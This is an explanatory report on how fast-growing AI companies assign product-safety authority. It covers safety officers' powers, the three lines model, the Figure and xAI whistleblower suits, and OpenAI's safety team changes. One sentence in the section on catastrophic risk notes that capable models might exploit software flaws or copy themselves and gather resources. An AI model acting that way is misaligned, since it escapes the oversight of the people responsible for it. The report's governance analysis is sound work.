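# Who owns product safety at fast-growing AI startups: officers, teams, boards and investors

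## What owning product safety means in a venture-backed AI company

Product safety in an AI company is the work of preventing a product from harming its users and other people. The harm may be ordinary, as when a chatbot gives bad advice to a distressed teenager or a robot arm strikes a warehouse worker. It could also be catastrophic, for example if a model helped someone build a biological weapon. The person who owns product safety makes the decisions this work depends on and is accountable for the results. In a young company, the owner is usually whoever runs the company, often by default.

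Most fast-growing AI companies rely on venture capital, money from investors who buy shares in a private company and hope to sell them later for much more. This funding affects whom the chief executive answers to and what the staff stand to gain from a launch, and both matter for safety.

### How a venture-backed company works

A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The company sells new shares to investors in rounds. After a first "seed" round, these are usually called Series A, Series B, and so on. The letters show the order of the rounds and little else. Apptronik, a Texas maker of humanoid robots, raised more than $935 million in its Series A alone (Apptronik 2026). Few companies reach a Series H, as Fortune (2026) noted when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced one in May 2026.

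Each funding round sets a price per share, and the company's valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares. The pre-money valuation excludes the cash raised in the round, while the post-money valuation includes it. In March 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, or $852 billion post-money, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. The new investors' stake is therefore about 14% of the company (122 divided by 852).

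A valuation applies the price of the newest shares to all the old ones, which nobody has offered to buy at that price, so OpenAI's $852 billion valuation does not mean it had that much in the bank. Nor had it necessarily received all $122 billion from that round, because $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon promised depended on later conditions. A valuation also depends on which shares are counted. At its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion with stock options and restricted stock included and about $1.1 trillion without them (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026).

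Shareholders elect a board of directors. Founders and the lead investor in each round usually negotiate over the seats, so a typical board has founders, investors and perhaps an outsider or two. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss her. She decides nearly everything else, including product safety, unless somebody has arranged otherwise. In practice the board has less control than its formal powers suggest. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), a study of how AI companies could assign risk work, points out that outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them. A founder who is also chief executive, director and a large shareholder may control many of the votes that could remove her.

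Employees take part of their pay in shares, or in options to buy shares later at a price fixed today. They can't turn shares into cash until someone buys them. Some companies arrange a sale before they go public. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff who had held their shares for at least two years sold $6.6 billion worth at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI vinde acțiuni de 6,6 miliarde de dolari pentru a-și motiva angajații*. Engineers who test a product for harm therefore often own part of the company whose launch they may have to delay.

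Venture investors make their money when they sell, so they expect the company to find a buyer or list on a stock exchange. Anthropic stopped being a venture-backed company in the strict sense on November 18, 2026, when it priced its shares for listing at $83 each (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Each of its seven co-founders planned to sell roughly $260 million of stock and keep a stake worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), ABC News expected the listing to add pressure for profit. OpenAI has postponed its own listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, says it did so to address safety concerns.

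### Five decision rights

Owning product safety covers at least five separate rights, so it is hard to name a single owner. These are the right to set the standard a product must meet, to decide on its release, to stop a launch or withdraw the product afterwards, to be told about test results and incidents, and to check that the tests happened and the reports are true.

A hypothetical company of 50 people sells schools a homework tutor built on a larger developer's model. It wants to add a voice mode before term starts. Testers run 10,000 practice conversations, and in 12 of them the voice mode goes along with a student who talks about hurting himself, which exceeds the company's limit of 10.

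If the chief executive holds all five rights, she sets the limit and can change it. After seeing 12 failures, she could raise the limit from 10 to 15, launch on time, and leave the change out of her next report to the board. Even a well-meaning chief executive might do this, because she has promised investors a date, the schools are waiting, and 12 is close to 10. The arrangement is fast and makes it clear who was responsible, and a careful chief executive may well do better than a quarrelsome committee. But the safety of the product then depends on her judgement when she is under the most pressure to launch.

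The same company could divide the rights as follows.

| Decision right | What it settles for the voice mode | One way to divide it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | How many unsafe replies in 10,000 are too many | The safety officer proposes a limit and the board approves it |
| Decide on release | Launch now, launch for older students only, or wait | The head of product, within the limit |
| Stop | Hold the launch, or switch the voice mode off later | The safety officer; only the chief executive can lift the stop, in writing |
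| Be told | Who hears of the 12 failures, and of later incidents | The board and the schools, within a fixed number of days |
| Check | Whether the 12 should have been 40 | Someone outside the product team who reports to the board |

With the rights divided this way, the chief executive can still launch with 12 failures, but only by asking the board to change the limit or by overruling the safety officer in writing. This takes time and will cause arguments. The rights are valuable mostly in combination, since each tends to be weak alone. A safety officer who writes the standard but cannot stop a launch can only advise. The power to stop a launch is useless to someone who learns about it after it happens. A director who has only the right to be told can only complain or resign.

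Rights over product safety can also be indirect. At Anthropic, an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes directors who fill a majority of the board's seats, but the prospectus gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* noted. Those directors could stop a launch, but the trust's voting power does not ensure that they would hear of a problem in time.

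### The three lines model

Banks and other large companies have a standard way to divide risk work, called the three lines model. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, who manage its risks day to day. The second line is specialists in risk, law and compliance, who help the product teams and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else's risk work and reports to the board, not to management. The model's origins are obscure, but it probably dates from around 2000, and it spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

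Schuett worked out how AI companies could adopt the three lines model. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) gives a similar but shorter mapping and proposes that audit committees ask whether the three lines work. Schuett had research labs and big technology companies in mind, so the model would need some adapting to fit a company of 50 people.

In the company of 50, the first line is the product lead and the engineers, with one executive at the top, perhaps the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting that top responsibility between executives because doing so dilutes it. The company will have no risk department, so the second line is probably one safety officer with help from an outside law firm, and it matters that she does not work for the product lead. No company of this size has an internal audit team either. Schuett says a research lab without one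 should give the task to at least one person, and a startup could do the same, so long as that person can go straight to the board. It could also hire an outside auditor, who will be more independent but will know less about the company and see it only at one moment. Real independence is hard to achieve in a company this small, but it can still make sure that nobody checks their own work.

In a company of 5,000 people, each line has its own hierarchy. Managers of individual products have the first level of responsibility and report problems to an executive. A chief risk officer runs the second line alongside the legal and compliance teams. Schuett found that such departments at big technology companies mostly worried about lawsuits and reputation. He would broaden their role before creating a new AI risk team, since a new team could make it less clear who is responsible. The third line has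 a head of internal audit who reports to the board's audit committee, and some auditors must learn enough about AI to question the people who build it.

The model is widely used. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, and in a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland the figure was 88%. But auditors are hardly neutral, and wide use doesn't show that the model reduces harm. Schuett could find no good study of whether it does. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Schuett also found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or the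 research labs had adopted the full model.

Critics of the model have mostly studied banks. Schuett lists four weaknesses that Arndorfer and Minto identified in 2015: product staff have incentives to favour profit over safety, the second line sits too close to them, it often lacks the skill to challenge them, and internal audit is only as good as the people doing it. A startup probably has all four to a greater degree. Another criticism is that having several layers of oversight lets the people in each layer relax. Schuett accepts that these are real shortcomings but thinks they count against poor versions of the model, not the model itself. That view is reasonable given the evidence, but unproven.

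The three lines model also does not settle ownership. It covers checking and reporting well but leaves open whose decision stands when the second line objects to a launch, so a company that adopts it still has to write down who can stop a release. Schuett counts a legal team as second line only if it has no decision power. If the same holds for a safety team, then one with a veto belongs to the first line, and somebody else must challenge its decisions.

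### Everyday harm and catastrophic risk

The tutor's 12 bad conversations are everyday harm. Each could be grave for one student, but each affects few people, and such failures are common enough to count. Catastrophic risk is the chance that a single failure or misuse hurts a great many people. For example, Schuett (2023) writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the most capable models might find and exploit software flaws, explain how to acquire biological weapons, or at some point copy themselves and gather resources. He notes that some researchers think these fears are overblown or the present risk is low.

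Companies often assign everyday harm and catastrophic risk to different teams, for practical reasons. Staff who deal with everyday harm learn from complaints, usage records and injury reports, and they can repair a product after launch. Staff who deal with catastrophic risk cannot wait to learn from bioweapon incidents, so they must test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The first team needs people such as child-safety specialists or mechanical engineers, while the second needs biologists and security researchers. Their standards also differ, because a company can defend a limit of 10 unsafe replies in 10,000 but would struggle to defend any limit of that kind for usable weapons instructions.

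This split can leave a case with neither team. Suppose a student asks the tutor, over several evenings, how to poison the school's water. The child-safety staff may take it for a weapons question, and the weapons specialists may think it too small for them. Schuett's 2022 article describes this type of gap, in which two teams each wrongly assume that the other is handling a risk. For catastrophic risks, he prefers duplicated work to a gap in coverage. Somebody senior to both teams has to be responsible for the cases that fall between them.

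When a company builds on another developer's model, the two companies share responsibility for safety. Apptronik is developing its next robots with Google DeepMind, whose Gemini Robotics models power them. The model supplier is better placed to test what the model can do, while the robot maker knows more about what happens when a robot falls on someone. Neither can handle all of safety alone, so their contract has to give each the right to safety information from the other.

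### How fast the price can move

Working arrangements of this kind take months to set up. A valuation can change in a day, when a round closes.

Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, had the steepest rise in valuation of the companies here. Its former head of product safety sued it over his dismissal, as Ngo reported in *Engineer says he was fired* (2025). The company was valued at $2.6 billion in February 2024, according to *Align Ventures Invests in Figure AI’s $675 Million Series B* (2024), a notice from Cooley, an investor's law firm. Figure announced a valuation of $39 billion in September 2025. Quartz (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) put it at $965 billion in May. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* cites unnamed sources for OpenAI's latest valuation. Apptronik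 represents the smaller companies that apply AI to a particular job. PYMNTS's *Apptronik Raises $520 Million to Roll Out Humanoid Robot* relayed a CNBC report of its valuation.

| Company | Earlier price paid | Later price paid | Multiple | Price reported as sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure AI | $2.6 billion (February 2024) | $39 billion (September 2025) | 15 | |
| OpenAI | $852 billion (March 2026) | $1.25 trillion (November 2026, unnamed sources) | 1.5 | $1.4 trillion (September 2026) |
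| Anthropic | $380 billion (February 2026) | $965 billion (May 2026) | 2.5 | |
| Anthropic, at its listing | $965 billion (May 2026) | $1.5 trillion, options included (November 2026) | 1.6 | |
| Apptronik | Not stated (2025) | About $5 billion (February 2026, press report) | 3 | |

"Paid" includes money that investors had committed but not yet handed over. The last column is much less reliable. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion and got $1.25 trillion, after the market for AI shares had fallen, but CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* put the request at $1.5 trillion. Confusion between pre-money and post-money figures causes smaller errors. Gurman and Tan (2024), in *Jeff Bezos and Nvidia join OpenAI and Microsoft*, gave roughly $2 billion for Figure's 2024 round, and adding the $675 million of new money brings that to about Cooley's $2.6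 billion.

This kind of growth comes in jumps. Figure's valuation rose fifteenfold in 19 months to $39 billion, which was still its latest announced valuation in November 2026, according to SmartAsset's *Figure AI IPO* (2026). Anthropic's more than doubled between February and May 2026. A board that meets quarterly could have had only one meeting during that rise to ask whether the company's safety arrangements still fitted its size.

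## Naming a safety officer and protecting the post

A board that meets four times a year cannot hold back a launch at short notice, so someone who works at the company every day has to hold most of the decision rights over product safety. When the chief executive hands some of those rights to a safety officer, an outsider can't tell from the title alone how much power the officer has. A "head of safety" may be able to stop a launch, or may be an engineer whose written advice the chief executive can ignore and whom she can dismiss at any time.

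The difference lies in the terms of the post. Founders can easily leave these vague before any dispute arises, and nobody tests them until the officer objects to something the company badly wants to do. Two former employees of AI companies, Robert Gruendel of Figure and Devin Kim of Elon Musk's xAI, have sued over what they say happened to them when they raised such objections.

### Six terms to settle in writing

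The first term to settle is scope, the list of products, people and harms that the officer answers for, because the other terms depend on it. A narrow scope, such as catastrophic risk only, suits a large developer that can hire a specialist and has other staff for everyday harm. A broad scope suits the 50-person tutoring company, where nobody would be responsible for harms outside its one safety officer's scope. Some things are easy to leave out of the scope. A robot maker's prototypes can hurt the staff who stand beside them long before there are any customers. When a company builds on another developer's model, its product changes whenever the supplier updates that model, even if its own engineers changed nothing. Companies also make safety promises to investors and large customers, and somebody has to keep track of those promises when plans change.

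In the weakest version of the power to delay a release, the officer only gives advice, which is quick and leaves no doubt that whoever launched the product is responsible for it. A stronger version lets the officer hold a launch for a fixed time, say ten working days. The tutoring company's voice mode had 12 failures in 10,000 conversations, two more than its limit of 10. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, a test of that size would still find 12 or more failures about 30% of the time, so the product lead and the officer could reasonably disagree about whether the result was bad luck or a warning. A ten-day hold gives them time to run a larger test, and the company knows in advance how long the delay will last.

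The strongest form of the post gives the officer a veto that only the chief executive or the board can lift. But she will tend to be too cautious, because she takes the blame if a product she approved hurts someone and none for the sales lost to a needless delay. Letting the chief executive overrule her in writing corrects for this and leaves a record of who decided.

The rule for what happens when the officer does nothing can matter as much as her formal power. When she is too busy to review a launch, requiring her signature delays it, while allowing launches unless she objects lets it through unchecked. The tutoring company might require her signature for new features that talk to children and let routine fixes through unless she objects.

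The company also has to decide who directs the officer's work and sets her pay. If she reports to the head of product or engineering, she hears about problems early and works closely with the people who can fix them, but her boss is the person who promised the launch date. A general counsel has no launch date to meet but might neglect a harm that is unlikely to reach a court, because legal departments usually focus on lawsuits and reputation. Reporting to the chief executive gives the officer authority across every department, but this arrangement fails when the chief executive is the one rushing a launch. Reporting only to the board avoids that problem, but part-time directors can't manage anyone's daily work, and an officer outside the chief executive's meetings will hear about launches late.

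A sensible compromise is for the chief executive to direct the safety officer's daily work and the board to decide her appointment, pay and removal. To limit how much she gains financially from a launch, the board could give her more salary and fewer stock options, though this is hard for a startup short of cash.

Having her own budget lets the officer order a test without asking for money from the team whose product she is testing. The budget need not be large. For the tutoring company, it might cover one outside test each quarter and the computing time for reruns. The argument against a separate budget is that small companies need to move money around quickly, and a reserved sum may sit unused while the product team lacks a tester. The company could instead let the officer spend up to an agreed limit from general funds and explain the spending afterwards.

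Direct access to the safety officer gives directors a source of information besides the executives. If the officer has to initiate each conversation, she is likely to put it off, because going over the chief executive's head is close to an accusation. A regular session with a director, without the chief executive in the room, avoids this problem because it happens whether or not anything is wrong. Chief executives may dislike these sessions, with some reason, since an officer who takes every lost argument to the board draws directors into management and makes her colleagues less candid with her. Even so, a company can hold regular sessions for ordinary reports and also let the officer call a director at once in an emergency.

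Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff at any time without giving a reason, so a safety officer who uses her powers against the chief executive may lose her job for it. A fixed term of, say, three years would protect her well, but it would also make a bad hire harder to remove, and a startup may outgrow its first safety officer within a year. A lighter rule requires the board's consent to a dismissal, with written reasons and a chance for the officer to answer them before the directors vote. A chief executive who cannot dismiss an officer can still sideline her, for example by no longer inviting her to meetings, so either rule should also cover demotion and cuts to her scope, staff or budget.

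### Posts at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose role covers catastrophic risk. The October 2024 version, which Anthropic has since revised, gave the officer wide formal powers. The officer approved training and release decisions that depended on a model's dangerous capabilities and, together with the chief executive, made the final judgement on whether a model had stayed below a capability threshold. The officer also oversaw the resources for carrying out the policy, received reports from staff who believed the company was breaking it, and had to tell the board about serious breaches. The officer could propose changes to the policy, but only the board could approve them.

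A joint decision leaves open what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree. The choice of person may have mattered more than the wording. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is much harder to sideline than a recent hire from outside and has more standing to insist on a delay, but he also has far more money at stake in the company and so more to lose from one.

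OpenAI's safety executives advise on model releases but do not have the final say. Under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, at a salary of $555,000 plus shares, to lead the technical work under the framework. That person runs the tests for dangerous capabilities and the study of threats, and so strongly influences what the company knows about a model, but can only make recommendations about its release. The post was in the Safety Systems organisation, whose head had a wider scope but also had no final say over releases under the framework.

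Anthropic's version has a second person sign off on the decision, which makes it harder for a chief executive to launch alone. OpenAI's makes it clearer who is answerable for a launch. In either company, an adviser whom the chief executive always heeds has more influence than an approver who never refuses, so formal powers only partly determine a safety officer's influence.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

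Figure offered Robert Gruendel a job in August 2024. He had worked on robot safety for more than 20 years and had been a principal engineer at Amazon. According to *'Skull-Cracking Force'* (2025), an article about his lawsuit, Figure's executives told him safety was a top priority, and he formally started on October 7 as principal robotic safety engineer. He also describes himself as the company's Head of Product Safety. This account of his time there comes from his complaint, and Figure says his claims are false.

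Gruendel alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor with experience in chip manufacturing, according to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety roadmap but told him they disliked written product requirements. Gruendel answered that this was abnormal in machinery safety. Working without them would have weakened his post considerably, because he could not have shown that a robot violated an unwritten requirement. He also alleges that the vice-president of commercial told him the company would ignore his safety requirements because Adcock "would shoot us if we did it".

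Early in 2025 Figure turned from industrial work towards homes, and Adcock, the chief executive, asked Gruendel what it would take to put its robots in them. Gruendel wrote another roadmap and held a meeting about it, but Adcock skipped it. Gruendel then sent him a shorter version and, he says, got no answer. Their regular safety meetings went from weekly to quarterly, according to *California Engineer at Figure AI Claims He Was Fired in Retaliation* by McCormack Law Firm, which has no part in the case.

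Figure also asked Gruendel to present a safety roadmap to two prospective investors, both of whom later funded the company. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) quotes his description of it as a "product safety plan which contributed to their decision to invest". He had warned executives not to "downgrade" the plan. He alleges that they "gutted" it the same month Figure closed the investment round, which valued the company at $39 billion. He also alleges that he told them the cuts "could be interpreted as fraudulent". *'Skull-Cracking Force'* attributes the cuts to Edelberg.

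Whether the change misled anyone depends on what the plan promised and what the investors knew when they paid. Plans for new machines change all the time, so it would be unremarkable if Figure cut this one for technical reasons and told the investors. But if Figure kept a strong plan for the pitch and dropped it once it had the money, the investors bought shares in a riskier company than they thought.

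In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. According to his complaint, as reported by Gizmodo, the force was 20 times the threshold of pain and more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. The next day the vice-president of growth told him he would get a raise of $10,000 a year and praised his "continued growth and impact". Gruendel then wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury. When he got no reply, he told Edelberg that the company must immediately move staff away from the robots. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot once punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep and narrowly missing an employee standing next to it.

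Gruendel pressed for an emergency stop button to protect staff. He says Figure first helped with this work and then largely abandoned it. He also alleges that the company removed a safety feature because someone, whom McCormack identifies as the chief engineer, disliked how it looked. According to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the French law firm DDG, the complaint is that the company removed the feature without approval from those responsible for safety.

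Figure dismissed Gruendel on September 2, 2025. The vice-president who had praised him in July delivered the news, and the stated reason was a "change in business direction". Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported that he filed suit on November 21 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He is suing for retaliation and wrongful termination.

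A spokesperson for Figure told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel's lawyer, Robert Ottinger, replied that the case would expose the danger of rushing to market (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*).

Gruendel's best evidence is the timing. Figure raised his pay in late July and dismissed him five weeks later, within days of his most detailed written complaints. It has also given two reasons for the dismissal, a change of direction and poor performance, that are not obviously consistent. California law presumes that some dismissals of this kind are retaliatory unless the employer can rebut the presumption.

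Each of these facts could also have an innocent explanation. Companies often give a vague reason to soften a dismissal for performance, and a vice-president of growth may not have been the best judge of safety engineering. On June 30 Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn, although that post was about the robot's battery. Much of the dispute concerns test results, messages and a written review, so a court should be able to check more of it than in most dismissal disputes.

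### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in 2024 as one of its earliest employees. According to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's summary of the case, he worked on the post-training team, which shapes how a model behaves after its main training. He later led work on research tools. He held a leadership position within months of joining, and he says he became a prominent advocate of safety inside the company. Unlike Gruendel, Kim was hired for other work and took up safety as a cause.

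Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to carry out appropriate safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted those instructions and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim insisted on. Kim complained repeatedly that neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", giving examples from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that, according to the complaint, Ba abruptly dismissed Kim in September 2025, just before he was due to give a presentation on AI safety to the company's leadership.

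Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court on June 9, 2026, claiming retaliation and wrongful discharge (Berg, 2026, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). Neither company immediately commented.

Without an account from xAI, the evidence is thinner here than in Gruendel's case. Kim sued nine months after his dismissal and three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market listing, when a company has most reason to want a lawsuit resolved. The week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, announced that he would be its president. The timing may have been tactical, but that has no bearing on whether his claims are true.

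Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) notes that the suit came months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. That episode makes it easier to believe that Grok's safeguards were weak, but it doesn't show why Ba dismissed Kim. The claim about Musk is especially hard to assess from outside, because a chief executive can sincerely ask for safety testing and still reward the manager who ships on time.

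### Which terms would have mattered

Both accounts come from people who lost their jobs. Officers who got their way have no reason to sue, so these cases can show how a post might fail but not how often it does.

If Gruendel's account is accurate, his warnings went to Adcock, Edelberg and other executives, the people whose decisions he was questioning. A quarterly session with a director might not have helped, because only five weeks passed between his raise and his dismissal, and the chance of a session falling in that period is only a little more than one in three. The right to call a director at once would have been more useful to him.

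Gruendel also needed the power to order people away from a running robot and keep it switched off until it had a reliable emergency stop. This is a more modest power than a veto over product launches, and it fits the danger he described, which was to employees in the building. Figure would have lost some testing time. A rule that nobody removes a safety feature without the officer's written approval would have covered the one that somebody found ugly. Whoever disliked it would have had to persuade Gruendel or get Adcock to overrule him on the record.

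Protection from dismissal is harder to judge, because a good rule has to work even if Figure is telling the truth about Gruendel's poor performance. In that case, a three-year term would have left the company with a safety officer it thought was bad at the job, while its robots were strong enough to hurt people. Requiring the board's consent to a dismissal works better whether or not Figure's account is true. Managers with evidence of poor performance could have shown it to the directors and had an answer within a couple of weeks. If Gruendel had not performed poorly, the directors would have heard about the impact tests before they voted. The rule might still have secured him only a hearing, because the directors could have sided with Adcock.

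His authority had allegedly begun to shrink well before September, as his meetings with the chief executive were cut from 52 a year to four. A rule about dismissal alone would not have covered this. If such a cut had required the board's approval, or even just written notice to the board, the directors would have had an early sign that something was wrong.

Before investing, the two investors who saw the roadmap could have asked Figure to promise to tell them about any material change to it. Figure would still have been free to change the plan, and the promise would have burdened it little unless it had something to hide.

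In Kim's case, the main gap was that safety testing wasn't part of his job. If Musk did expect it, nobody below him was effectively responsible for it, because Kim had other work and Ba could overrule him. A written mandate would have given Kim, or someone better suited to the role, the authority to insist on testing. That person would also have needed a reporting line that bypassed Ba, since a supervisor who can both refuse the tests and dismiss the person asking for them can block the testing. xAI could also have had a rule that a scheduled safety presentation goes ahead even if its author leaves, with a colleague giving it instead. Such a rule would take almost no effort and would remove one possible motive for dismissing someone the week before a presentation.

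## Where the safety team sits in the organisation

A safety officer can't test every product herself, so she gets staff as the company grows. The department they belong to determines who chooses what they work on, who writes their performance reviews and so influences their pay, and how early they see a new product.

Suppose the tutoring company has grown to 200 people. Four product teams build the tutor, its voice mode, an essay marker and an app for parents, and a research group now trains the company's own small models. Eight people work on safety. The company could place them in four ways.

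### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who sets priorities | Who writes the performance review | When safety staff first see a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety department | The safety officer | The safety officer | When a product team submits it for review, often close to launch |
| Team inside research | The head of research | A research manager | While the model is still in training |
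| Specialists spread across product teams | The head of each product | The same product head | At the first design meeting |
| Small central group, with other specialists in product teams | The central group for company-wide standards, product heads for daily work | The safety officer, the product head, or both | At the first design meeting for the specialists, and when test results arrive for the central group |

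In a separate department, a tester can report a bad result without annoying the person who decides her pay. The safety officer can also move all eight people to whichever product worries her most. When this arrangement fails, it is usually because the safety staff find things out too late. If the voice team hands over its product two weeks before term, and the testers trace a fault to how the company trained the model, the repair might take two months. The company must then miss the start of term or launch with the fault. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which colleagues may file warnings with a central team and nobody acts on them.

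A safety team inside the research group sees the model while its training is still easy to change. Its members use the same tools as the researchers, who are more likely to treat them as colleagues. But when safety and research both want the same computing time, the decision falls to one manager, whose success usually depends on the model. Research groups also tend to reward new findings, so nobody may want to spend a year improving how the company handles complaints from schools. A company that builds entirely on another developer's model may have no research group to put the team in.

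Specialists who sit with the product teams know the products best and can change a design before anyone writes code. But managers with launch dates to meet write their performance reviews, so specialists who want a promotion soon learn which objections those managers will tolerate. The company can also easily miss patterns that span teams. If four teams each investigate a type of complaint only after ten reports, and each receives six reports of students coaxing the product into giving extreme diet advice, no team will investigate even though the company has 24 reports.

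In a mixed arrangement, the company might place six specialists in the product teams and keep two in a central group that sets test methods and reads everyone's results. The central group would probably have noticed the 24 reports. But each specialist has two bosses, and when the bosses disagree, she will tend to follow the one who writes her review. If that is the product head, the arrangement works much like the one with no central group. Two people may also be too few to check what four teams tell them.

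The mixed arrangement is probably best for a company of this size, provided the safety officer writes the reviews and the product heads only contribute to them. This advice rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, because AI companies rarely keep one arrangement long enough for anyone to measure its effects. OpenAI, for example, has changed its arrangement repeatedly.

### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to early 2026

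In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work among three teams. Safety Systems dealt mainly with models already in use. Preparedness, created that year and led by Aleksander Madry, assessed the most advanced models for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological threats and greater autonomy, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, sought ways to control future AI systems much smarter than people, according to Fortune (2025).

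This division let each team specialise, but no launch depended on Superalignment's work, so that work was easy to postpone. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power and reportedly never delivered it. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike criticised the company publicly as he left.

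In mid-2024, OpenAI moved Madry from Preparedness to a role on AI reasoning, and a different team took over his safety responsibilities. Other safety researchers left around the same time. Fortune (2024) treated the departures as a possible sign of how careful the company was, while OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record.

OpenAI disbanded a second team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser who led the team's work, had advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. He resigned to do independent policy research and said he was leaving partly so that he could publish more freely. He also said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready, and that he didn't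 think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

The team's economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, and the remaining staff joined other teams. Some of its projects went to Mission Alignment, a team under Joshua Achiam that Sam Altman had announced on September 25, 2024. Its purpose was to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded that team too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became "chief futurist". He has since left the company.

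The work may have continued after these closures, because most of the staff stayed. But a team's leader can raise its subject with executives as part of her job, and after a closure it is less clear who will. After OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, for example, someone else there could still have told the board that the company wasn't ready, but it was no longer obvious whose job that was.

Leaders changed often even where a team survived. After Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led Preparedness until he left the post to become an intern on one of OpenAI's healthcare teams. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead the team, which had then had at least three leaders in under three years. OpenAI also brought its safety governance together under the Safety Advisory Group. This gave the company some continuity, because the group could keep making recommendations while the teams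 around it changed. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the group, left OpenAI in July 2026.

### The merger of safety and research in July 2026

By July 10, 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been a vice-president of research and head of alignment, the work of making models act as people intend, and became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relayed a Wired report. The order of events doesn't establish that Heidecke left because of the reorganisation.

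Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, pointed out that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. Glaese herself reports to Chen, according to the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. A dispute between safety and research that goes up this line therefore reaches two executives with research goals before it reaches Altman.

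Chen argued that safety staff needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". He wrote in his memo to staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after shorter cycles, which had made safety work harder than ever to coordinate.

There is a strong argument for having safety staff work on a model from the start. Developers shape much of a model's behaviour during training, through the examples they choose and the answers they reward. A team that receives the finished model can recommend filters or a delay, but by then changing the model itself is expensive. A three-week review also takes up an eighth of a 24-week development cycle but half of a six-week one, so a company in a hurry will be tempted to cut it. Safety staff who have been involved throughout depend less on that final review. The merger also gave a bigger job to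 someone who had led alignment work, so it could as easily have increased safety's influence on research as research's influence on safety.

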